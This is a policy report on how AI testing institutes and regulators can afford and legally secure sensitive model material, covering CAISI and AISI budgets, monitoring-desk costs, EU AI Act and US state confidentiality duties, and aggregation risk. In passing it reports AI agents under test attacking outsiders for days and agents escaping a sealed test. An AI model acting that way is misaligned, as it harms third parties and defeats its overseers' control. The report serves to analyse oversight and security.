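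## Budget and staffing figures: what a small testing institute can afford

Most AI testing institutes have little money to spend on live monitoring, good logs and tests of their own defences. CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, and a security desk staffed day and night could use up 14% of that. CAISI does not have to pay for such a desk alone, because it can rely on its parent department and on agencies that already guard secrets, but that help has drawbacks.

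### Budgets and headcounts

The $15 million figure comes from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. It combines $10 million from Congress with half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal agencies' technology. A loan like this is an awkward way to pay for permanent security staff, whose salaries will continue after the two years end.

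CAISI's funding from Congress is also uncertain, because it has a maximum but no guaranteed minimum. In the 2026 spending statement, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, lawmakers told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, but "up to" $10 million through CAISI. According to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for full funding of NIST's AI work, NIST received $1.85 billion in total, so CAISI's maximum is about half of one percent of NIST's budget.

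AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The funding ratio implies a British budget of nearly $90 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISI's $10 million budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, which implies about $80 million for AISI. The New York Times gives a much larger figure for AISI, £360 million (about $480 million), but that must cover several years. It would last five or six years at $80 million to $90 million a year.

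AISI has roughly 100 employees, while CAISI has about 30. The difference in their budgets overstates the difference in what each can spend on its own security, because AISI also funds outside research. In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), mentions grant programmes that drew thousands of proposals. Beaumont also reports that the institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025 and had agreed to share data with Google DeepMind, so it has a good deal to protect.

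Figures for other institutes are less complete. In 2025 the European Commission said the EU AI Office had more than 125 staff, only some of whom worked in its AI safety unit. Canada's 2024 federal budget promised C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute, an average of about US$7 million a year. Japan's institute, which belongs to a government technology agency, had a few dozen staff in 2025. AISI is therefore unusually well funded, and its security is a poor guide to what the others can afford.

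### What Congress has done since the summer

In late June the House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill would authorise $20 million for the centre. Some lawmakers wanted more, but a House rule barred them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. A separate discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, which Tech Jack Solutions (2026) describes as an annual sum for 2027 to 2029.

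Even if either became law, CAISI would get the money only if Congress provided it in a separate appropriations bill, because an authorisation only allows spending. When the 2027 financial year began on October 1, Congress had passed none of the regular appropriations bills for it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). The government was running on a stopgap law that largely continued the previous year's spending and was due to expire on December 11. Agencies generally can't start new programmes under such a law, so this was a bad time for CAISI to plan a new security team.

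In November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its bills for 2027. Its draft for Commerce, Justice and the science agencies totals $81.1 billion, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That total is too large to show anything about an office that gets $10 million. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reports that by mid-November the committee's chair had not announced whether it would meet to debate its bills.

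The president's budget request for 2027 would cut both NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA (GovExec's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget*, 2026). Congress may well ignore it. For 2026 it rejected a proposed $150 million cut to NIST's research and standards work, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). More money is plausible, but in November the Associated Press still put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year.

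Funding can also arrive late. NIST's budget calendar includes an executive branch review of the agency's plan for spending the money Congress has approved (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). A manager who waits for that review before hiring an analyst may lose much of the year.

### The cost of a monitoring desk

In the July incident, AISI's agents began attacking outsiders about three days before an alert led anyone to stop them. One obvious remedy is to have people watching at all hours.

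A year has 8,760 hours, and one person works about 1,700 of them after holidays, training and sick leave. Keeping one analyst on watch at all times therefore takes about 5.15 full-time staff. Keeping two on watch, so that one can look into an alert while the other keeps watching, takes about 10.3. If each costs $200,000 a year, including benefits and equipment, the total is $2.06 million a year.

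| Annual budget | Share the desk would take |
|---|---|
| CAISI, from Congress alone: $10 million | 21% |
| CAISI in 2026, with half the loan: $15 million | 14% |
| CAISI under the House committee's bill: $20 million | 10% |
| AISI, estimated: $90 million | 2% |
| CAISI under the Great American AI Act draft: $100 million | 2% |

The $200,000 figure is an assumption, but the answer does not depend much on it. At $150,000, the desk would still take about 10% of CAISI's 2026 budget. It would also increase staff by about a third without adding anyone to test models. An institute with Canada's average budget would spend more than a quarter of it on the same desk.

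An institute could save money by running dangerous tests only when people are there to watch. Staffing two seats for ten hours every weekday takes about three people, which would use 4% of a $15 million budget. But tests of what agents can do on their own may last longer than a working day, and the worst of the Mythos 5 runs went on for 34 hours. The institute could pause a test each evening, though this would make the test slower and somewhat less realistic. Pausing would address the overnight risk from the model being tested, but a thief with a stolen password could still log in at night.

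### Why the real bill is different

CAISI wouldn't normally build such a desk from nothing. Its parent, the Commerce Department, already has staff who watch for intruders, manage email and laptops, and respond to incidents. Sharing them is far cheaper, and most small government offices do it. But the department's monitoring has done poorly in audits, and CAISI can do little to improve it.

An analyst at a shared desk who watches hundreds of systems also can't easily tell an intruder from one of CAISI's hacking tests. AISI's own testers could make sense of the July alert quickly because they knew what the agent was supposed to be doing. An institute that relies on its parent's desk still needs one of its own people on call, with the authority to stop a test. It could also set certain alarms to shut a test down automatically. This would ruin some tests, but that is a reasonable tradeoff when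 the model is good at hacking.

The calculation also omits the cost of storing the logs, repairing the flaws that analysts find, and occasionally hiring outsiders to attack the system. If a second AI model monitors the first, the institute must pay for that model's computing too. Ten analysts would be poor value if the institute could not afford engineers to act on the analysts' findings.

Some useful protections are cheap, however. AISI's search for flaws in its own platform cost little beyond staff time, and CAISI could delete old transcripts and close unused accounts for almost nothing. A tight budget is therefore a weak excuse for leaving a departed employee's account open, though it is a fair explanation for having no night shift.

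### Pay, clearances and rooms

An institute with enough money can still struggle to hire. The standard US federal pay scale tops out at just under $200,000 a year, while frontier laboratories have advertised research and engineering jobs at well over $300,000, plus shares. AISI has offered researchers up to about £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but low for a frontier laboratory.

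Low pay has not kept good researchers away altogether. CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer reports that the centre's technical talent is widely regarded as among the strongest in Washington. Researchers there can examine several companies' unreleased models, which few other jobs allow. A security engineer has less reason to accept the pay cut, because protecting a government cloud account is much like protecting any other. Institutes may therefore find it easier to recruit people who can break a model's safeguards than people who can protect the results. Shortages of security staff across the British government are consistent with this.

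New staff need security clearances for classified work, and the highest ones often take many months. If five of CAISI's roughly 30 staff left in a year and each replacement waited eight months for clearance, the centre would lose 40 person-months of classified work, more than three full-time employees do in a year. The replacements could do unclassified work in the meantime, but a developer may offer access to a model for only a few days, and an evaluator cleared a month later would miss the test. American clearances are also generally limited to citizens, which excludes many AI researchers.

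Rooms approved for secret material are also scarce because the building rules are strict, and AI equipment makes them harder to provide. A server with eight AI chips can draw 10 kilowatts or more, and its heat has to be removed from a room sealed to keep signals and sound in. NIST's ageing buildings are poorly suited to this. If CAISI booked another agency's room instead, it would have to work around that agency's schedule, and any night-shift analysts watching a test there would also need clearances.

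CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also been acting director of CAISI. The centre can run for a while without a permanent director, but someone has to decide whether to spend 14% of the budget on a monitoring desk, or to cancel a test because the room isn't secure. An acting director who also runs a $1.85 billion agency has little time for such decisions, and a new director may reverse them.

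### Borrowing security from someone else

However, a small institute may not need to buy any of this itself. Intelligence agencies have analysts on duty all night, and defence departments have classified networks. If a testing institute can use their facilities and staff, its own budget matters much less.

AISI is the best example of an institute that gets security help from elsewhere in government. It gets help from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, and according to Beaumont it ran several exercises and briefings with national security partners in 2025. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. An institute with such contacts can get expert help that doesn't appear in its budget, and is likely to get a quick response when something goes wrong.

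But in July AISI's research platform still had a serious flaw, and its tests ran without live monitoring. AISI's ties to an intelligence agency don't mean it works on that agency's systems. The cybersecurity centre can advise AISI on how to separate users, but AISI's own engineers have to do it.

CAISI can borrow security more fully, because its agreements provide for tests in classified environments. The owner of such an environment supplies the network, the guards and much of the monitoring. This suits a short, dangerous test very well but does less to protect the rest of CAISI's work, since staff who spend a week in a secure room still go back to ordinary offices to arrange the next test.

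Some lawmakers are considering moving the whole centre out of NIST. The AI Security and Innovation Act would require a study of making CAISI either part of another Commerce office or a separate agency within the department. A draft of the Great American AI Act would move it out of NIST and have it license the private organisations that audit AI companies. Members of the House Science Committee have also discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, according to two people who spoke to Transformer.

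They have reasons other than security. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding fault in an American company's product. But the choice of host would make a large difference to security:

- **Another part of Commerce** would change little, because CAISI would keep the same department's networks and the same shortage of security staff.
- **Energy** has national security facilities and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing. Its nuclear agency has already tested Claude in a Top Secret environment. CAISI would gain most from this move if it could use those facilities and not just the department's office network, which the SharePoint attackers reached.
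- **War** has the largest stock of classified networks and cleared staff, and expertise in how armies might use AI.
- **State** offers expertise in diplomacy. It detected the 2023 email theft, which shows skill in monitoring, but it has less obvious use for a secure AI laboratory.

Transformer expects CAISI to stay in NIST for some time. Moving it would bring its own security problems, such as transferring files and credentials between two departments while staff are unsure whether they will keep their jobs.

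### What the lender gets in return

An institute that borrows a room from an intelligence agency loses some independence. The agency may want to use a model's hacking skills or keep quiet about a flaw it could exploit, while the institute wants the developer to fix the problem. As the room's owner, the agency can also decide which tests come first. AI companies might hesitate to give an unreleased model to an institute hosted by an intelligence agency, although some would trust the agency's security more than NIST's.

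CAISI's case shows that political pressure can come without any borrowing. Last spring, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre, according to a report by The Information that CNA relayed. Under the plan reported in October, three senior officials would answer to those two men. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre might alter or tone down its findings to please the industry, while others thought closer ties could bring it influence and money. The centre does need more influence. It seems to have tested Anthropic's restricted models days before the government took them offline, but the results had little effect on the decision.

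The effect on speed depends on how much an institute borrows from intelligence agencies. AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, so working closely with these agencies need not slow a tester down. Working inside a classified network usually does, because someone has to approve each piece of software before it goes in and each result before it comes out. If the developer allows less than a week for testing, two days of approvals would take up much of that time.

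A government's willingness to publish seems to affect openness more than where the testers work, although secret agencies do publish little. AISI has a director from GCHQ and published a 35-page account of its own failure. CAISI belongs to a civilian science agency, yet in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Still, outsiders could not have learned from the July incident if AISI had run those tests on a secret network and classified the report.

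An institute that relies on another agency for security also needs that agency to have the capacity to help. The president has proposed cutting the budget of CISA, which supports other civilian agencies' security. An agency with fewer staff will protect its own systems first, and it can easily leave an office of 30 people until last.

### Smaller evaluators

AISI wrote in its October account of the repairs to its test environment that this kind of hardening burdens smaller evaluators most. The figures support this, since a monitoring seat needs five people whether the institute tests three models a year or 30, and a secure room costs about the same no matter how rarely it is used.

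A small institute saves months of programming by adopting tools that larger ones share. The AI Security Institute has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their conclusions against the transcript. Beaumont reports that governments, companies and academics around the world already use the institute's earlier testing tools. But a hacker who tampered with one of these tools might reach many testers at once, as the attackers did with Trivy.

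Private evaluators are in the hardest position. They have no parent department to run their email, they cannot call on a national cybersecurity centre as a sister agency, and they must compete with the laboratories for the same engineers. If governments want more private auditors and want each of them to keep out criminals, someone will have to pay for overnight security monitoring. The laboratories could pay through higher fees, but this would make the auditors more dependent on the companies they check. Governments could instead offer shared test facilities with one monitoring desk, which would cost much less per auditor but would put several companies' secrets in one place.

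## Legal texts: confidentiality duties under the EU AI Act and US state laws

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand confidential documents from AI companies and, in some cases, access to a model's weights. It also requires officials to keep this material secret and secure. The Act describes the Commission's powers in detail but states the security duty in only a few words, such as "adequate". California's law requires companies to file much less. It limits which officials may read some of the filings but, like the EU Act, does not set a measurable level of security.

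EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up copy of the amended text.

### What the Commission can demand

The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to the "provider", the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the technical and safety documents that the Act requires it to write, and for any other information needed to check compliance. Each request must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Those fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission has had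 these powers since August 2, 2026, and exercises them through the AI Office.

Article 92 lets the AI Office run its own tests on a model when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a "systemic" risk, one that could affect the whole EU. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, "including source code".

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can request access to the model's weights, to the machines that host it, and to its internal state while it runs, which testers may also modify. It can ask for every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The company must not impose technical limits that "materially impede" the evaluation. The regulation entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations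 and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

A government body can therefore legally demand access to the weights of a closed model. The regulation does not specify whether the Commission may also keep a copy. It refers to the machines hosting the model, which suggests that testers could work on the developer's own systems and leave the weights in the developer's custody. The Commission must set the technical means and conditions of access in each decision, so those terms would determine who holds the weights.

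A developer that strictly followed RAND's SL4 would have to refuse a lawful request, because SL4 never allows third parties access to weights and requires hardware that limits how much data can leave. The developer could try to keep the limit on outgoing data and argue that it does not materially impede the test, but the Commission might disagree.

The Commission can also require the developer to turn off any logging of what the testers do. This is reasonable because a developer that could watch the tests might train its next model to pass them. But organisations also use logs to detect intruders, so if someone stole a Commission tester's credentials while the developer's logging was off, the developer might not see the misuse. The Commission could keep and monitor its own log, but the article on access does not require it to.

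### What national authorities can demand

Article 74 covers AI systems, the products that companies build with models. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale meet EU rules, enforce many of the Act's rules on these systems. They can obtain full access to the provider's documentation and to the training and testing data for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some that employers use to select staff. This access can be remote, "subject to security safeguards", so the authorities don't always need their own copies.

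Under the Act, a national authority can obtain source code only if it needs the code to judge whether a system complies, and only after it has exhausted tests based on other material or found them insufficient. The threshold is lower for the Commission, which can request a general-purpose model's source code as soon as documents prove insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk.

Each of the 27 member states must name at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which approves the private organisations that certify high-risk systems. One body can do both jobs, so the minimum is 27 authorities across the EU. The total should be considerably higher, because Article 74 normally puts financial supervisors in charge of banks' AI systems and leaves AI in regulated products to the authorities that already oversee those products. For police systems, countries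 must choose a data protection authority or a body that meets similar conditions. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, acknowledges delays in setting up national governance.

Article 70 of the EU AI Act requires national competent authorities to "take appropriate measures to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity". They must also have enough permanent staff, with expertise that includes cybersecurity. Every two years, each member state must report to the Commission on its authorities' funding and staffing, including whether these are adequate. The report does not have to cover whether anyone has tested the authorities' systems, or what the testers found.

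### What the Digital Omnibus centralised

The Commission already had exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Omnibus extended that power to AI systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and to AI systems that belong to very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities kept enforcement in some areas, including critical infrastructure and the systems that police forces and banks provide. The change took effect on August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

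For these systems, the AI Office can now inspect a company's premises, order it to explain how a system works, and appoint outside experts and auditors. It can fine companies that refuse to comply and charge further penalties for each day of delay.

A company with one chatbot now answers mainly to the AI Office instead of to authorities across Europe, which should reduce the number of places that hold its files. But Osborne Clarke's text also requires the AI Office to send information to national authorities. The authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based must receive relevant information about serious incidents and a copy of each information request, which could reveal what the AI Office suspects. The AI Office must also share what it learns from monitoring with the relevant national authorities. The Omnibus therefore centralised decisions more than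 documents. Holding everything in one place would create a different risk, because one break-in could expose many companies.

The AI Office could reduce that risk by using its new power to order a company to keep documents that officials may need later. Officials could then read a sensitive file at the company's office and leave it there, because the company would not be allowed to destroy it. The Omnibus gives this power only for AI systems, although the Commission might get a similar result for models by agreement.

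### The first binding requests

The AI Office was receiving confidential information before it could enforce the rules. According to European Commission guidance, the office had been holding technical discussions with providers since 2025, and providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

The EU sent its first binding information requests in late August 2026, after that summer's hacking incidents involving AI models. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received questions about safety, security and training data, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, August 26, 2026).

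Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, which it dates to August 29. In one, the Commission asked companies how they protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, and about outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. On this account, the figure of 30 covers only the second set, so the number of companies that had to describe their security could be much smaller.

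The Commission did not name the recipients at first. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said it had left out some providers because it had recently been in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Commission was reviewing the replies on October 11, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which notes that a request does not establish a violation or impose a penalty.

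This is how oversight is supposed to work, but the replies are also worth stealing, because a company that answers fully tells the Commission how it guards its models and perhaps where its defences are incomplete. By autumn 2026 the Commission probably held such descriptions from at least two leading laboratories. It disclosed two breaches of its own systems the same year.

### Article 78

Article 78 is the Act's main protection for these replies. It binds the Commission, market surveillance authorities, the private certifiers known as notified bodies, and "any other natural or legal person involved" in applying the Act. The last group should include outside experts and contractors. Everyone bound by the article must protect trade secrets, source code, national security and the integrity of investigations, among other things. Recital 167, in the Act's preamble, gives the purpose as "trustful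 and constructive cooperation" between authorities.

Article 78 also contains three duties that bear directly on theft.

Under Article 78 of the EU AI Act, authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess risks and exercise their powers. This may be the Act's most useful security measure, because hackers cannot steal data from an authority that never requested it. But the Commission has broad powers and decides in the first instance what it needs. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) objects instead that "strictly necessary" is undefined and sets too high a threshold for regulators, though it treats the phrase as a limit on disclosure, whereas Article 78 applies it to requests. A narrow reading would hinder investigators, but it would also reduce the amount of data that hackers could steal.

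Authorities must have "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures". Article 78 does not mention encryption, staff vetting, separate networks or any particular kind of attacker.

They must also delete data once they no longer need it for its original purpose. OPM might have lost far fewer records if such a rule had been strictly enforced there. But the Act sets no deadline, and a regulator can nearly always find a reason to keep a file. For example, the AI Office generally has five years to penalise a violation of the rules on AI systems, so an official could argue for keeping the evidence at least that long.

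The Act is more specific about police and immigration authorities that develop their own high-risk AI systems. Their technical documentation must remain on their premises. Regulators can see it immediately or obtain a copy, but only staff with the right security clearance may read it. The Act has no similar rule for the security plan of a company whose model could help someone build a biological weapon.

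### Where one document can go

If a laboratory sends the AI Office its security plan in reply to a binding request, the plan could reach the following people, though most documents would never go to all of them.

| Recipient | How they obtain it | Does custody change? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | The Commission requests it from the laboratory | Yes, the Commission now holds a copy |
| Scientific panel | The AI Office gives up to three members access | Not if they can only view it on the office's system |
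| Outside experts | The Commission appoints them to evaluate the model | Yes, if they work on their own computers |
| National market surveillance authority | It asks the AI Office for information it could not get elsewhere | Yes |
| National body that protects fundamental rights | It asks the market surveillance authority | Yes, if it receives a copy |
| Lawyers and experts for another company under investigation | The Commission opens its case file to them | Yes, if the Commission sends it electronically |
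| Regulator outside the EU | The Commission or a member state shares it under a confidentiality agreement | Yes |

The scientific panel has the most careful procedure for obtaining a company's information. It consists of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. According to the preamble to the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the member acting as rapporteur for a task must justify the request and get the support of a third of the panel, or 20 people if all 60 places are filled. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate.

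Only the rapporteur and the contributors to that task, normally two, can see the answer. They must first describe how they will keep it confidential, and the AI Office can refuse access if it foresees a security risk. The AI Office must provide secure technical means for reading the material. Experts must follow the Commission's internal rules on classified and sensitive information, and the Commission can dismiss them if they don't.

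Restricting access in this way is sensible, but it may be awkward in practice. The panel can formally warn the AI Office about a dangerous model only if a majority of its members agree. If the warning depended on a confidential document, most of those voting might not have read it. They would have to rely on a summary, or more of them would need access to the document.

The rules for outside experts who evaluate models are looser. Before appointing a person or firm as an expert, the European Commission must consider whether they have security protocols or access to them, but the regulation sets no minimum for those protocols. Experts must promise to maintain the protocols, and the duties to protect and delete data also apply to experts. The Commission may end the appointment of an expert who fails to keep information safe, though the information may already have leaked by then.

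A laboratory can comment on the choice of expert, but only on the person's expertise, independence and ability to work diligently. The regulation does not list weak security as a separate ground. A laboratory could argue that an evaluator who leaves API keys in a shared folder isn't diligent, and the Commission would decide whether to accept that argument.

National authorities can obtain the security plan through Article 75. If an authority investigating a high-risk product built on the laboratory's model cannot get the information it needs, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. The plan could be relevant because high-risk systems have to meet cybersecurity requirements, though the AI Office could send only an extract. Once the document arrives, its safety depends on the national authority's computers, which may be much less secure than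 the Commission's.

The national authority may then have to share the document again. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can request documents they need for their work on high-risk systems. Since the Omnibus, these requests go through the market surveillance authority. Article 78 applies at every step, but nobody has to check a recipient's security before passing the document on.

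A company's rivals might also gain access to its security plan. Suppose the Commission investigates one laboratory, and the case file includes another laboratory's security plan for comparison. Because the laboratory under investigation has a right to defend itself, the Commission normally opens the unredacted file to a small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts. They may not show the documents to their client. If one of them takes a job with that client or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation, the Commission must be told.

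Lawyers in competition cases already work under similar terms. The Commission can also limit the risk by making people read the most sensitive papers at its own premises or, in exceptional circumstances, by withholding a document. But a law firm that receives the file electronically becomes another target for hackers, and its promise of confidentiality does not stop them.

Under the regulation, a laboratory that supplied the document voluntarily has also agreed that the Commission may give others access to it in this way. Companies that cooperate in informal talks should therefore clearly mark the secrets in their documents before sending them.

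### California and New York

California's main frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and leaves most sensitive material with the companies. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights. They can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain these redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

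The state's Office of Emergency Services receives some confidential filings. Large developers send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, normally every three months. They must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. The theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so the state might never receive a report of a quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service.

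These filings are exempt from California's public records law. The office must let only staff with a specific need to know see the summaries about internal models, and must take "all necessary precautions" to protect them from unauthorised access. This is slightly more concrete than Article 78, because it restricts who inside the agency may read a file. The office can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. It must first consider the risks to security and trade secrets, but the law sets no security standard for the recipients.

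SB 53 does not require AI developers to hire outside auditors. If a developer hires one, their contract largely determines how the auditor must protect the developer's documents. A large developer can insist on strict terms and inspect the auditor's systems before handing anything over. It can't do this with a regulator that has a legal right to the documents.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and generally requires AI developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The department already has detailed cybersecurity rules for the banks and insurers it supervises, most of which must run annual penetration tests and use multi-factor authentication. The rules don't apply to the department itself, but they would be a good starting point for deciding how it should protect AI companies' reports.

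California asks for summaries and incident reports, while the Commission can demand the underlying documents and the model itself. Hackers who broke into both would probably learn much more from the Commission. However, California's officials also have less evidence to help them catch a company that is misleading them.

### If the regulator loses the file

The EU AI Act's articles on confidentiality and security do not set a measurable level of protection, such as one of RAND's Security Levels, or require an outside inspection of the authorities' systems. Article 78 does not oblige an authority to tell a company when its documents are stolen, although companies must promptly report serious incidents to the EU.

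The EU AI Act treats private certifiers more strictly than public regulators. A notified body that breaks its obligations, which include confidentiality and suitable cybersecurity, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover. Each member state decides whether public authorities can be fined. A fine would give a careless authority a reason to spend more on security, though it would not compensate the company whose information leaked.

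Other laws fill some of these gaps. The Commission must follow the EU's 2023 cybersecurity regulation, which requires regular assessments and quick incident reports to CERT-EU. Many national authorities have similar duties under the EU's NIS2 Directive. A company could also sue the Commission for damages under the EU treaties, but it would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of the law and a real loss caused by that breach. Causation would be difficult to prove if a rival simply released a better model a year later, because the secret could also have leaked from the company itself or a former employee.

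There is a reasonable case for flexible wording. Lawmakers adopted the Act in 2024, the same year RAND published its Security Levels and two years before AI agents escaped from a sealed test at OpenAI. A list of required controls from 2024 would probably already be out of date, and authorities might have treated it as all they had to do. With a word like "adequate", the required security rises as attackers improve. Flexible wording also lets a regulator protect a pathogen transcript more strictly than a copyright summary.

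European data protection law shows that this can work. It requires "appropriate" security for personal data, which is just as vague, but courts and regulators have given the word a practical meaning over time. In 2019 hackers stole the data of millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, and one of the victims sued. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a theft alone did not prove the agency's security was inappropriate, but that the agency had to prove it was appropriate. Data protection regulators can also investigate such cases and issue fines.

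No regulator has that role for the trade secrets in an AI company's filings, so "adequate" is likely to mean whatever the authority considers enough. The Commission could change this without amending the Act. When it requests access to a model, it already has to specify the conditions, which could include which attackers its testers' systems can withstand. In its code of practice, the Commission asks AI companies to name the attackers they plan for.

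## Risk models: one overseer holding material from every laboratory

An overseer that collects files from several AI companies creates aggregation risk, a danger that would not exist if each company kept its own files. One break-in can expose every company. Files that reveal little separately may reveal something important when read together. A large collection is also worth more effort to steal, so it attracts more capable thieves, as the US Office of Personnel Management's archive of background checks probably did.

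### One break-in, five companies

Suppose five laboratories have each written a security plan, and each has a 2% chance per year of having its plan stolen. An overseer holds copies of all five and has a 5% chance per year of having the whole set stolen. These percentages are invented, because nobody has published enough data to estimate the real ones. Suppose also that the break-ins are independent, so one doesn't make another more likely.

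Without the overseer, the expected number of companies exposed in a year is 5 × 0.02 = 0.10, or one company per decade on average. With the overseer, a plan stays secret only if thieves get neither copy, and the probability of that is 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931. Each company's annual chance of exposure is therefore 6.9%, and the expected number exposed rises to about 0.35 a year.

The overseer raises the chance that at least one company is exposed in a given year from 9.6% to 14.1%. It raises the chance that all five are exposed in the same year far more, from about three in a billion (0.02⁵) to about 5%, because a single theft from the overseer replaces the five separate thefts that would otherwise be needed. With the overseer, every company loses its plan in about a third of the years when any company is exposed.

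In general, if *n* laboratories each have a risk *p* and the overseer has a risk *q*, the overseer adds *n* × *q* × (1 − *p*) to the expected number of companies exposed. Changing one invented assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Expected companies exposed, without and with the overseer | All five exposed, without and with the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories 2%, overseer 5% | 0.10 and 0.35 | 3 in a billion and 5% |
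| Laboratories 20%, overseer 5% | 1.00 and 1.20 | 0.03% and 5% |
| Laboratories 2%, overseer 1% | 0.10 and 0.15 | 3 in a billion and 1% |
| Overseer at 5% holds a tenth of each company's material | 0.10 and 0.12 companies' worth of material | 3 in a billion and 5%, usually with only a tenth lost |

If the laboratories are easy to steal from, adding the overseer raises the expected number of laboratories whose material is stolen by only a fifth, partly because some of what thieves take from it will already have been stolen from the laboratories. An overseer that is safer than every laboratory still adds risk, because it holds a second copy that can be stolen and does nothing to protect the first. Governments may well guard secrets better than companies do, but that alone doesn't make it safe to give them copies.

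Holding only a tenth of the material greatly reduces the amount a thief can take from the overseer, but not the chance that all five companies lose something. It also matters which tenth the overseer holds, because a thief who wants to break into the laboratories would be satisfied with the security plans alone.

### Companies that already share a weak point

Three in a billion is the least realistic of these numbers, because laboratories share suppliers. In March 2026, hackers breached Mercor, a training-data company that had worked for Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They got in through an altered version of the LiteLLM software that was available for about 40 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The breach exposed about four terabytes of data, which may have included how Mercor's clients select and label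 training data. How much the laboratories lost is unconfirmed.

Testing firms can also be a shared weak point. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that incidents at three developers involved one firm. Those incidents concerned the containment of AI models during tests, not the theft of files, but they show that one contractor's mistakes can affect several developers.

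If half of each laboratory's 2% risk comes from a single supplier they all use, the chance that all five are exposed is about 1% without an overseer and about 6% with one. The overseer makes that outcome six times as likely, compared with about 16 million times as likely if the laboratories' risks were fully independent. Six times is still a large increase, but it is closer to the risk companies already accept when they hire a supplier.

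### What the files reveal together

A laboratory's security plan might name the contractors that label its data, which is a minor detail on its own. But someone with all five plans could see that every laboratory uses the same contractor, and would then know where one break-in could do the most damage.

American secrecy rules cover this problem under the name "compilation". *Executive Order 13526*, the 2009 order on classified information published by the Information Security Oversight Office, allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the separate items do not, and if that connection meets the usual standard for classification. NASA's version of the rule, reprinted in LegalFix's *§ 1203.302*, defines a compilation as an aggregate of existing unclassified items, which suggests that a folder of documents could qualify even if nobody has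 summarised them.

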